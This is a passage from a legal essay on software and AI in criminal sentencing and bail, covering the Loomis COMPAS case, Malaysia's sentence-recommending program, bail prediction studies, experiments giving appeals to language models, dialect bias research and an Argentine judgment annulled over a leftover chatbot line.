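Illinois and Chicago sued DHS and its agencies on 12 January 2026 over Operation Midway Blitz, an immigration enforcement campaign that began in the Chicago area in September 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*, they argued that deploying Border Patrol agents went beyond what Congress had authorised and violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026)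 challenges the scanning policy and the warrantless arrests separately.

The main objection to the app is that officers use it to collect biometric data too early. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* reports that Illinois and Chicago are arguing in a lawsuit that federal law allows officers inside the country to collect this data only after deportation proceedings have begun. With Mobile Fortify, officers collect the data first and use it to find out whether they have any reason to begin proceedings. The complaint also relies on the Illinois constitution, which protects privacy more explicitly than the federal one.

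On 30 November 2026 Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case without deciding whether the scans were lawful. She held that Illinois and Chicago lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because many agents had left before the state and city sued and future misconduct was speculative. Miller (2026) reports in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* that she wrote that she "does not condone" the government's conduct, and that she gave the state and city until 1 February 2027 to try again. An appeals court had already thrown out her order limiting the agents' use of force. Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) reports that she advised the state and city to focus on policies that affect them directly and that agents are enforcing at the time of filing.

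Gutierrez might not find it much easier to stop the scans. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked could not get an order against chokeholds without showing that they were likely to choke him again. A citizen scanned once and released would similarly have to show that agents were likely to scan him again. He could seek damages, but the Court has made it very hard to sue individual federal officers for violating the Constitution. A constitutional ban on delegated arrests would need to specify who can sue to enforce it, or agents might finish an operation before any judge could rule on it.

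## Sentencing advice from software in Wisconsin and Malaysia

A convicted defendant can appeal his sentence, while people whom agents scan in the street may struggle to get a court to hear them. Sentencing appeals have forced judges to say what part software may play. In Wisconsin the software produces a risk score, and the judge must decide how it should affect the sentence. The Malaysian program recommends the sentence itself, such as ten months in jail.

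### Eric Loomis's risk score

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences, saying he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the judge, Scott Horne, could still consider them at sentencing, and he found the prosecution's version more convincing.

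The presentence report included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial program made by a company then called Northpointe. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, any new crime and violent crime. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor urged Horne to use them anyway. Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

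Loomis asked for a new sentencing. His expert witness testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne answered that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score. The case reached the state's highest court, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) sets out three objections, all based on due process:

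1. Loomis could not check the score's accuracy, because Northpointe kept its formula as a trade secret.
2. The score described a group of people, so using it denied him an individual sentence.
3. The program took his sex into account.

All seven justices ruled against him. On the first objection, they said he could check the information used to produce the score. The report listed 21 questions and his answers, including his 12 earlier arrests, and the judge had seen nothing that Loomis had not. On the second, they agreed that a sentence determined by the score might violate due process, but thought a judge who also weighed other evidence could use a score to help fit the sentence to the person. On the third, they accepted that men reoffend more often than women, so a program that ignored sex would misjudge both. Loomis had not brought a claim under the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts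 sex discrimination, and the court did not decide whether one would have succeeded.

The answer to the first objection is the least convincing, because a defendant who knows the program counted 12 arrests still cannot tell whether they raised his score from four to nine or hardly changed it.

The court also set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may the score be the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently, and every presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry these warnings:

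- The company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies suggest that the program rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

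This is close to a rule against basing a sentence on the score alone, plus a required warning, and the limits are hard to apply together. When the choice is between probation and prison, asking whether a defendant can live safely in the community is much the same as asking whether to imprison him. Horne had cited the score on that question. The justices found no violation because he had other reasons for the sentence and had said that the score made no difference. But he said so while defending his own sentence, and nobody could test whether it was true.

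Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote a separate opinion to clarify that a judge may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. The distinction may not help much in practice, because a judge who gives a score any weight relies on it to that extent. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which an appeal court could at least check. She also complained that her colleagues had refused a brief from Northpointe, even though the lawyers on both sides could answer few of the court's questions about how COMPAS worked.

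In *Artificial Administration in Action*, Daly reads the ruling as an attempt to keep sentencing a moral judgment that statistics may inform but not replace. He doubts that this compromise will last, partly because of automation bias. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### A group's record and one man's case

Suppose Walter Dunn had only stolen a car. A program finds 1,000 earlier defendants of his age with the same number of arrests and history on probation. Police arrested 600 of them again within two years, so the program puts Dunn's risk at 60 percent. That figure is accurate for the group, but it does not show whether Dunn himself will be arrested again. A judge who imprisoned all 1,000 because of their score would lock up 400 people whom the police would not have arrested again within two years.

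The figure also depends on how the program forms the group. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 had steady jobs, and police rearrested 70 of those 200. If Dunn has a steady job and the program takes jobs into account, his risk is 35 percent. Both figures are correct, although nothing about Dunn has changed.

A finding that Dunn took the car, by contrast, rests on evidence about him, such as a fingerprint on the steering wheel. He can answer it with other evidence about himself, such as proof that the owner had given him a lift. The 60 percent figure is much harder for him to answer. If he shows that he has reformed, the prosecutor can say that the figure already allows for 400 people in 1,000 who stay out of trouble. The Wisconsin corrections department has acknowledged that, because the program scores by group, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision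 will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expects its staff to disagree with the program in about 10 percent of cases.

Judges also generalise from groups. When Horne took Loomis's failures under supervision as a sign that Loomis would fail again, he was presumably drawing on other offenders he had seen. Nobody can predict what a person will do without some idea of what similar people have done, so the objection to group data cannot justify banning scores while allowing judges' hunches. It does support letting a judge depart from the score for reasons the questionnaire leaves out. Sentencing also has aims other than preventing crime, and the Wisconsin justices noted that risk has no bearing on how much punishment someone deserves for what he has done.

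Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, the program had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with about 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe replied that people with the same score had similar rearrest rates whatever their race. Both claims could be true. Statisticians soon showed that when two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect program generally cannot meet both standards of fairness. Choosing between the standards is a moral decision, and a judge who sees only the score has no part in it.

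### Private firms and public punishment

Nishi argues in *Privatizing Sentencing* (*Columbia Law Review*, 2019) that states have given private companies sentencing power by buying their risk assessment tools. The argument starts from choices that every developer has to make, such as whether to count an arrest as reoffending or only a conviction, and whether to count new offences over one year or ten. The developer also decides which places' records to use, how to fill gaps in them, and where medium risk ends and high risk begins. A legislature could debate these questions of criminal policy, but companies usually settle them, and the judge sees only the result.

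Judges can't easily correct for choices they don't know about. Trade secrecy hides some of them, and Nishi thinks publishing the computer code would help little because most judges could not read it. The court in *Loomis* was reassured that the judge and the defendant had the same information. Nishi points out that this reasoning would also justify using a tool that neither of them understood.

A judge in that position may ignore the score or defer to it. In another Wisconsin case, Paul Zilly had agreed with prosecutors on a year in jail for theft. The judge saw Zilly's COMPAS score, rejected the deal and gave him two years in prison and three of supervision. The judge later reduced the sentence and said that without COMPAS he would probably have given eighteen months in prison, six months less than he first imposed.

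Nishi judges whether this transfer of power is acceptable using the private delegation doctrine, a set of court rulings about laws that give government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners make labour agreements binding on the others in their area. Four years later it upheld a new coal law under which producers only proposed prices and a public commission could reject or change them. Nishi draws two concerns from these and later cases: conflicts of interest and a lack of government oversight.

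A company that makes risk-scoring software has a reason to prefer scores that are too high to scores that are too low. If someone the program rated low risk commits a murder, the company looks bad, but nobody can identify a particular prisoner who would have stayed out of trouble. Oversight is also limited, because state laws often direct judges to consult a tool but give little guidance on how to build it.

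The Supreme Court has not struck down a law under this doctrine since 1936, and Nishi does not expect risk scores to change that. The article instead proposes that public sentencing commissions define reoffending, choose the data and set the highest acceptable error rate. Companies would have to report how often their tools are wrong, both overall and for different groups.

These reforms would provide much of the public control that the argument from condemnation requires. They would not answer Loomis's second objection, because a formula written by civil servants also describes a group. Nishi's argument also depends on how much judges defer to scores, and Nishi concedes that Zilly's case is only an anecdote.

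### A recommended sentence on the courtroom screen

On 19 February 2020, a magistrate's court in Kota Kinabalu, in the Malaysian state of Sabah, began using a program that recommends sentences. Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the neighbouring state of Sarawak, had built it with the judiciary. *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022) reports that the company used data from 2014 to 2019 and removed race from the calculation after concerns about bias. The magistrate enters details such as the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the weight of any drugs. The program compares these with earlier cases and recommends a sentence or a range (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice*, 2026). Nationality and occupation could still partly indicate an offender's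 race.

Outsiders have had to guess at the software's method. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, suggest that it could use linear regression to estimate the length of a sentence from past cases, and logistic regression to estimate the probability of a particular outcome, such as prison instead of a fine.

David Wong, then chief judge of Sabah and Sarawak, defended the program as a way to make sentences more consistent, according to SoyaCincau (2020). But a program trained on past sentences also reproduces any habit of punishing small drug offences too harshly, which is the danger Thomsen saw.

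The first defendant, Christopher Divingson Moinol, was 26 and unemployed. He pleaded guilty to possessing 0.16 grams of methamphetamine, an offence that carried up to five years in jail. The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* reports that a screen in the courtroom showed the program's recommendation of nine months, and that the magistrate, Jessica Ombou Kakayun, imposed it. The second defendant, Denis Modili, had a sixteenth as much of the drug, but the program recommended ten months. The magistrate gave him twelve to deter others. Another detail, such as a criminal record, may explain why the program treated Modili more severely, but a defendant would need to know which detail it was to dispute it.

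Hamid Ismail, who represented both men, objected that the program breached the Malaysian constitution. Article 5(1) forbids depriving anyone of liberty "save in accordance with law", and Article 8(1) guarantees equality before the law. He told the magistrate that the court should consider only the material before it and that the program might influence the court's thinking, according to SAYS's *A Malaysian Court Just Sentenced 2 Drug Accused Using Artificial Intelligence*. He later said that the Criminal Procedure Code does not provide for AI in the courts.

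The argument about undisclosed material is strong. Judges everywhere look at earlier sentences, but a defence lawyer can usually read those cases too and argue that the client's is different. The lawyer can't do that if nobody knows which cases produced the recommendation. The argument from equality is weaker, because the program was meant to treat similar offenders alike. The magistrate used the program despite the objection. The High Court later reduced Modili's sentence without explaining why, which left the constitutional question unanswered.

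Magistrates often departed from the program's recommendations. Chandran cites an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, which found that judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the recommendation in a third of cases. In other cases, they gave lower sentences because of mitigating circumstances, or higher ones because they thought the recommended sentence would not deter anyone. In a 2021 assault case in Kuala Lumpur, the program suggested a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the court imposed 1,800. In 2025, the High Court in Sandakan upheld a ten-month sentence that matched the recommendation, because the magistrate had considered the relevant principles.

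This does not look like automation bias, but a recommendation can influence a sentence even when the judge departs from it. In a 2006 study, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals to roll dice before proposing a sentence for a fictional shoplifter. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either three or nine. People who rolled nine proposed about eight months on average, and people who rolled three proposed about five. The magistrate who gave Modili twelve months may have started from the ten on the screen. Ismail, who worried most about young magistrates, told Chandran that "the AI acts like a senior judge."

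The program spread before anyone had settled these questions. Courts in Kuala Lumpur began using it in mid-2021 for 20 types of crime, and the Bar Council, the lawyers' body, complained that it had received no guidelines. The program's recommendations to these mainland courts were still based on sentencing patterns in Sabah and Sarawak, on Borneo. The nationwide trial was due to end in April 2022, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice was still describing the program as in use in July 2026. Malaysia had no rules specifically on AI in criminal proceedings by then, and its government calls the program's output a "non-binding guideline". The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) reports that researchers have begun asking judges and magistrates what they think of the program.

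China has used such tools for longer and explicitly limits them. A district court in the city of Zibo was using software to calculate prison terms by 2006, and some later systems warn a judge whose draft sentence differs sharply from those in similar cases. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court said that AI must not decide cases in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Under its guidance, judges may use AI output only as a reference and remain responsible for their decisions, and court staff may stop using the tool at any time. Five months earlier, the *South China Morning Post* had reported that judges had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing why they rejected its advice. Such a duty encourages judges to agree with the software, as a permissive policy on face matches encourages immigration officers to do. The guidance is not part of China's constitution,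 and the court can change it.

### What judges do with risk scores

Virginia offers a good test of how judges respond to risk scores. Much of Nishi's complaint does not apply to its tool, which a public sentencing commission wrote as a simple points system that anyone could read. The legislature wanted alternatives to prison for about a quarter of the nonviolent offenders who would otherwise go there. From 2002, judges across the state received scores for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud.

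In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after the change. They also compared how judges treated people on either side of the score at which the tool stopped recommending an alternative to prison. In response to the scores, judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

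Much of the explanation is how the judges treated young people. Young offenders are more likely to commit new crimes, so the original version of the tool added 13 points for anyone under 30. A total above 35 ruled out a recommendation for an alternative to prison. Judges often went easier on young people anyway, because they considered them less to blame. They were weighing how much punishment a young person deserved, which the score did not measure, as well as the risk of new crimes, so their leniency would count as a mistake only if sentences were judged on prediction alone.

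Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a score used in decisions about release before trial. It estimates the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. Whether the judge saw the score depended on whether the case number was odd or even. In 1,891 cases, seeing the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what the arrested people did afterwards. Weak evidence suggested that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores. The trial covered only one county, and it tested the effect of showing judges the score, not whether decisions based on the score alone would have been better.

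In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider risk scores when setting bail. Stevenson found that the law produced only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges went back to their old habits.

These studies give little support to the idea that judges generally let a risk score decide. That weakens Nishi's argument that companies have gained great power over sentences, but the concern remains, because the average effect can be near zero even if the effect on someone like Zilly is large. A risk score also leaves much of the decision to the judge. A program that recommends a particular sentence and gives fluent reasons for it may be much harder to ignore, and the studies in Virginia and Dane County didn't test one.

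### A forgiving video and a new sentencing

In *State v. Horcasitas*, the Arizona case, AI software was used to create a forgiving video of a dead man, Chris Pelkey, but it gave no advice. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot Pelkey at a traffic light. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, who helped create the video, later said the aim was "to make the judge cry" and to humanise her brother, according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025).

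The family wanted the maximum sentence, but the video they made was milder. It may even have helped Horcasitas. Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* reports that the judge let his sentence for a second offence run at the same time as the ten and a half years for manslaughter, although the state had asked for consecutive sentences.

On appeal, the state and the victim's family argued that the video was clearly credited to the sister and was no different from other videos that families show, according to Mealey's' *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). Because his lawyer had not objected at the sentencing, Horcasitas had to show a fundamental error, which is harder than showing an ordinary one, and he succeeded. Brown explains that the court accepted the genuine recordings of Pelkey but found the artificial part too unreliable.

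*Loomis* and *Horcasitas* are both due process cases in which a judge mentioned computer-generated material at sentencing, but the two courts handled uncertainty about its effect differently. The Wisconsin justices accepted Horne's statement that the score had not affected the sentence. The Arizona court found the judge's reliance on the video enough to require a new sentencing, even though the video had been disclosed as artificial. The Wisconsin court, by contrast, expected written warnings to help judges give a doubtful score its proper weight.

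This is partly because researchers can test a risk score against what people later did, but cannot test the words a sister imagined for her dead brother. One New York study had found COMPAS about 71 percent accurate in predicting reoffending. So Loomis might have lost in Arizona too, but the argument would have been about whether the score was reliable enough to use, and Horne's assurance would have counted for less. An appeal court can examine reliability with studies and expert witnesses, but it has to rely largely on the judge's own account to find out whether a score was "determinative".

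Neither Arizona's approach nor Wisconsin's would reliably prevent a magistrate from copying a program's recommended sentence. In Arizona, a defendant would first have to show that the program was unreliable. In Wisconsin, the magistrate could satisfy the court by listing other reasons for the same sentence.

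## Experiments that put AI in the judge's place

The judges in Wisconsin, Virginia and Malaysia saw a program's output and then made their own decisions. Researchers have also given a program the judge's whole task and compared its decisions with those of real judges. The comparison is easiest for bail, because researchers can check whether a released defendant came back to court.

### Predicting who will come back to court

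In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues published a study of bail in New York City, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. They trained a program on hundreds of thousands of past cases to predict from a defendant's age, criminal record and current charge whether that person would miss court.

When a judge jailed a defendant whom the program would have released, nobody knows what the defendant would have done if free, so nobody can check which decision was right. The judge may also have noticed something that was not in the file, such as how the defendant behaved in the courtroom.

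The researchers made use of large differences in leniency among judges who heard similar cases. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers take the lenient judges' 90, whose later behaviour is on record, and have the program pick the ten it rates riskiest to jail. That leaves 80 people free, as under the strict judges. If fewer of these 80 miss court than of the strict judges' 80, the program has chosen better, as it did in New York.

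This comparison works only when the program jails more people than the lenient judges did. To estimate the effect of replacing every decision, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the program could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no more missed court dates. The gains shrank but did not disappear when the researchers assumed that the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested. The main outcome was failure to appear in court, although summaries often describe the second estimate as "no increase in crime".

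This is probably the best evidence for delegating a coercive decision. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, has since argued that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones, and that the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. A program with the New York results would keep many people out of jail, and a defender of human judges has to explain why those people should be jailed so that a human can make the decision.

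But the program cannot choose between the two estimates, because whether a city should have fewer missed court dates or fewer people in jail is a policy question. A more accurate program only improves the options. It is also unclear how far the judges were making mistakes. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) points out that many New York judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge, although the statute was meant to exclude both, so they were partly pursuing a different goal. This explains only part of the gap, because the program also did well on other outcomes, including violent crime.

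A city could let its judges override the program. Testing whether the overrides help requires comparing judge and program at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will see more of them miss court even if she is good at predicting who will. Economists who made this comparison in a large American city found that nine in ten judges did worse with their overrides than the program would have done alone. Most of the overrides were no better than random choices. The remaining tenth of judges beat the program. They seemed to make better use of information that the program lacked, and to react less to dramatic recent events. A rule that a human must always make the final decision would therefore have made bail decisions in that city less accurate on average, although some defendants would have gained from it.

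### An appeal about war crimes

No later event shows whether a court was right to uphold a conviction, so researchers write cases in which the correct legal answer is known. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal modelled on that of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, who had supported another army that attacked civilians. The legal question was whether someone in his position is guilty only if he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

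Some of the judges received an earlier ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction. The others received a ruling that required it, which supported reversal. The researchers also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants, whose characters were irrelevant to the legal question. Ante Horvat regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, while Borislav Vuković mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

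The earlier ruling had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the ruling would matter more than the defendant. None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons.

Posner and Saran gave the same appeal to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, running each of the four versions 25 times. It upheld the conviction in 98 percent of runs when the earlier ruling supported conviction, and in about 76 percent when the ruling supported reversal. The defendant's character made no significant difference. GPT-4o differed most from the judges when the law was against the sympathetic defendant, Horvat. It upheld his conviction every time, while the judges did so 40 percent of the time. In three of the 31 human decisions, the judge's reasons supported the opposite result. GPT-4o never made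 that mistake, although the judges had only an hour.

Although GPT-4o tended to follow precedent, it still upheld about three quarters of the convictions when the earlier ruling supported reversal. This was not strictly an error, because the ruling was persuasive rather than binding. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding convictions, perhaps because most real appeals fail. Such a bias would be a serious fault in a criminal court, and an innocent prisoner could not detect it from the model's reasons.

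Posner and Saran repeated the test 14 times, mostly with newer models. In 12 of the repeats, the model decided more like the 91 law students in a similar experiment than like the judges. But several newer models did react to the defendant's character, and one run of Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the subtle details about character because it worked partly from summaries. This is doubtful, because those details were in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

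### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Because American judges rarely hear war crimes appeals, Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges an ordinary lawsuit. In the case, a passenger is badly hurt in a car her friend is driving, and her pain, scars and loss of enjoyment of life are worth $750,000. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000, and Nebraska law has no limit. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

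The researchers varied the following:

- **The court.** Wyoming has a strict rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, which looks for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to mean the state where both friends lived.
- **The place.** The accident happens in Kansas and the friends live in Nebraska, or the reverse.
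- **The people.** Either Parker or Rodgers is the more sympathetic, through details such as working as a paramedic or dealing drugs.

The judges chose the legally expected answer 52 percent of the time. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, ran the case 200 times on GPT-5, which chose the expected answer every time. So did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, chose it only 50 percent of the time. Sympathy for Parker or Rodgers had no significant effect on the judges or any of the models.

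The limit on damages does seem to have affected the judges. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, although the law required it in 46 percent. In one Wyoming version, with the accident in Kansas and a sympathetic Parker, only a third of the judges followed the rule. That group was very small, but the rule was clear, so the judges who departed from it could hardly have thought the law left them a choice.

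By contrast, Posner and Saran read South Dakota's standard as allowing a judge to apply the law of the place of the accident if there are good reasons to, and one judge gave several, including Parker's long hospital treatment in Kansas. If they are right, some of the human "errors" were legitimate judgments, and the gap between 52 and 100 percent exaggerates the models' advantage.

### Why perfect rule-following may be a fault

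Legal scholars use the term "formalist" for a judge who follows the rules whatever the result. Legal realists argue that judges also respond to morality and policy, and that the law works better because they do. GPT-5 was a perfect formalist in the car accident case, but Posner and Saran do not conclude that it was the better judge.

One of their reasons is that legislators cannot foresee every case, so someone has to notice when a rule produces an absurd or cruel result. The limit on damages is an example. Kansas still had its limit when the judges took part in 2017 and 2018, but in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck it down as a violation of the right to a jury trial. The judges who avoided the limit disobeyed the law as it stood, but they were responding to an objection that a court soon accepted on constitutional grounds. A court system of perfect formalists might have kept applying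 the limit without questioning it.

This matters more for sentencing than for car accidents. Thomsen feared harsh sentencing laws with no judge to soften them, and a model that follows the law in all 200 runs makes that fear more concrete.

Posner and Saran also argue that if following precedent made GPT-4o a better judge than the professionals, it would make the law students better judges too, which few people believe. This is the weaker argument, because students may be worse than judges at most of the job and still be right about one narrow legal question, particularly if experience has taught the judges to reach the result they prefer and then write legal reasons for it.

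The war crimes appeal also reflects poorly on realism. Horvat and Vuković had done the same things but differed in their remorse, which normally affects the sentence rather than the finding of guilt. Judges who freed the man they liked without ever saying why were not correcting a bad law. Vuković could not have appealed against the real reason, because it was not in the decision.

Better instructions may not give a model the judgment it lacks. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, it again upheld Horvat's conviction and only added policy reasons. They think it may have absorbed the official account of judging, in which judges only apply rules, because most legal texts describe judging that way. Other researchers compared three models with judges and laypeople in about 50,000 decisions. The people tried to balance law and justice, but models told to follow the law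 largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice disregarded the law.

A related danger is that a few words of instruction can change the outcome. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in controversial criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. The political outlook Wu assigned to a juror strongly affected the severity of the verdict. A government that ran such a system could quickly make its courts harsher by editing instructions that no defendant would see.

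Posner and Saran can imagine AI deciding minor disputes that depend on mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results. A decision to imprison someone is rarely minor and often requires more than applying mechanical rules.

### Dialect and the death penalty

A model may react to how someone talks even if it ignores whether he is a paramedic or a drug dealer. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, without mentioning race. They used short texts, mostly from Twitter, in African American English and in standard American English. One began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy".

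The researchers told the models that the person who wrote a text had committed first-degree murder, and had them choose between a life sentence and a death sentence. The models chose death in 27.7 percent of cases when the text was in African American English and 22.8 percent when it was in standard English. In a separate test about an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of speakers of standard English. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the strongest associations were all positive, so an audit limited to direct questions would have missed the prejudice. Larger models showed more of this prejudice, and training on human feedback made no clear difference to it.

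The five-point gap does not predict what would happen after a full trial, because when a model has only one tweet to judge by, even a faint association with a dialect can tip its choice. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, found that facts can matter far more than style when a model has them. The experiment used consumers' complaints about banks, rewritten in the styles of people of different ages, education and social class. Changes to the relevant facts affected the decisions 49 to 387 times as much as changes of style. Still, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about compensation in 2.6 to 6.3 percent of comparisons. That much inconsistency may be tolerable in refunding bank fees, but not in ordering executions. Priest did not test African American English.

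The models in the death sentence test are now old, and no published study appears to have repeated it on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models still show the underlying prejudice. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All of them rated the same message as less professional and angrier, and its writer as less employable, when it was in African American English. When only a name indicated race, they favoured Black applicants for jobs. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected the kind of bias that is easiest to notice. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that naming the dialect made the bias worse, so instructions that warn a model about the bias might also worsen it. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found that neither a model's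 size nor its release date had a significant effect on the fairness of its judicial decisions.

People have the same prejudice. In an experiment cited by Hofmann and colleagues, listeners thought a Black speaker giving an alibi sounded more criminal when he used African American English. A program's prejudice is easier to measure and sometimes to reduce. When Priest had every complaint rewritten in one plain style before the decision, most of one model's gaps between educational and social groups disappeared, though two of another model's gaps reversed. But rewriting a capital defendant's plea for mercy in someone else's words would remove part of what the jury is supposed to judge. A single model used across a state would also bring the same prejudice to every courtroom, whereas a prejudiced judge affects only the defendants assigned to that judge.

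### What accuracy means for a sentence

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude set in two fictional cases of rape and violence with those set by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. Consistency is valuable in sentencing, since two people who commit the same crime should not get very different sentences because they came before different judges.

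The researchers also conclude that the models may be more accurate than the judges. Because nobody knows the correct sentence, they used the judges' average in its place, and all the models came closer to it than the judges did. They reason that a model that comes closer to this average than the judges do is also closer to any plausible correct sentence.

A program can be closer than judges to the average sentence and still be further from the deserved one. Averaging cancels the quirks of individual judges but keeps any mistake that most of them share. Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same crime. The average is 6 years. The judges differ from it by 2.4 years on average, while a program that always gives 7 years differs by only one, so the program counts as more accurate. But if the offender deserved 2 years, the program is wrong by 5 years every time,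 while the judges are wrong by 4 on average and one of them is exactly right.

More data would not solve this, because nothing a prisoner does later shows how long a sentence he deserved. New crimes after release show only whether punishment met one of its aims, and the Virginia judges who spared young offenders were pursuing another. Agreement with the law is a better test where the law fixes the answer, as Wyoming's accident rule does, but it is of little use for bank robbery, where the statute lets the judge choose from a wide range of sentences.

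Claims about accuracy therefore matter most for predictions of whether a defendant will flee or commit new crimes, where a program can turn out to be wrong and its developers can correct it. For the length of a sentence or the choice between life and death, "more accurate" can only mean closer to what judges usually do or to what a particular theory of punishment requires. Even if a program met the right standard every time, the objections based on respect and refusal would remain.

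## Whether existing constitutions already require a human judge

Most constitutions assign criminal cases to judges or juries without specifying that these must be human, because their drafters had no reason to. If "judge" already means a person, a government would have to amend its constitution before letting a program sentence defendants. Otherwise, an ordinary statute might be enough. Courts have rarely had to decide this. The closest cases so far involve human judges who used a chatbot to help write a judgment.

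### A leftover line in Argentina

In November 2023 somebody broke a window of a flat in Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, and stole 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. The police identified a suspect from security camera footage, and an expert thought the man in the footage closely resembled him. The suspect said he had been working elsewhere, and three witnesses supported him. His lawyer objected that nobody had shown how the police obtained the footage, and that the date of the expert's report did not match the date in the notice to the defence. He added that resemblance meant little in a town where, by his figure, 43 percent of people descend from the Mapuche, an Indigenous people. In June 2025 the trial judge, Carlos Richeri, convicted the man of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

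In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), three appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled a conviction because of a stray line in the judgment. Translated from Spanish, the line read "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". It appeared just above the section that rejected the lawyer's objections to the evidence. The judges annulled the conviction on 15 October 2025, without a request from either side.

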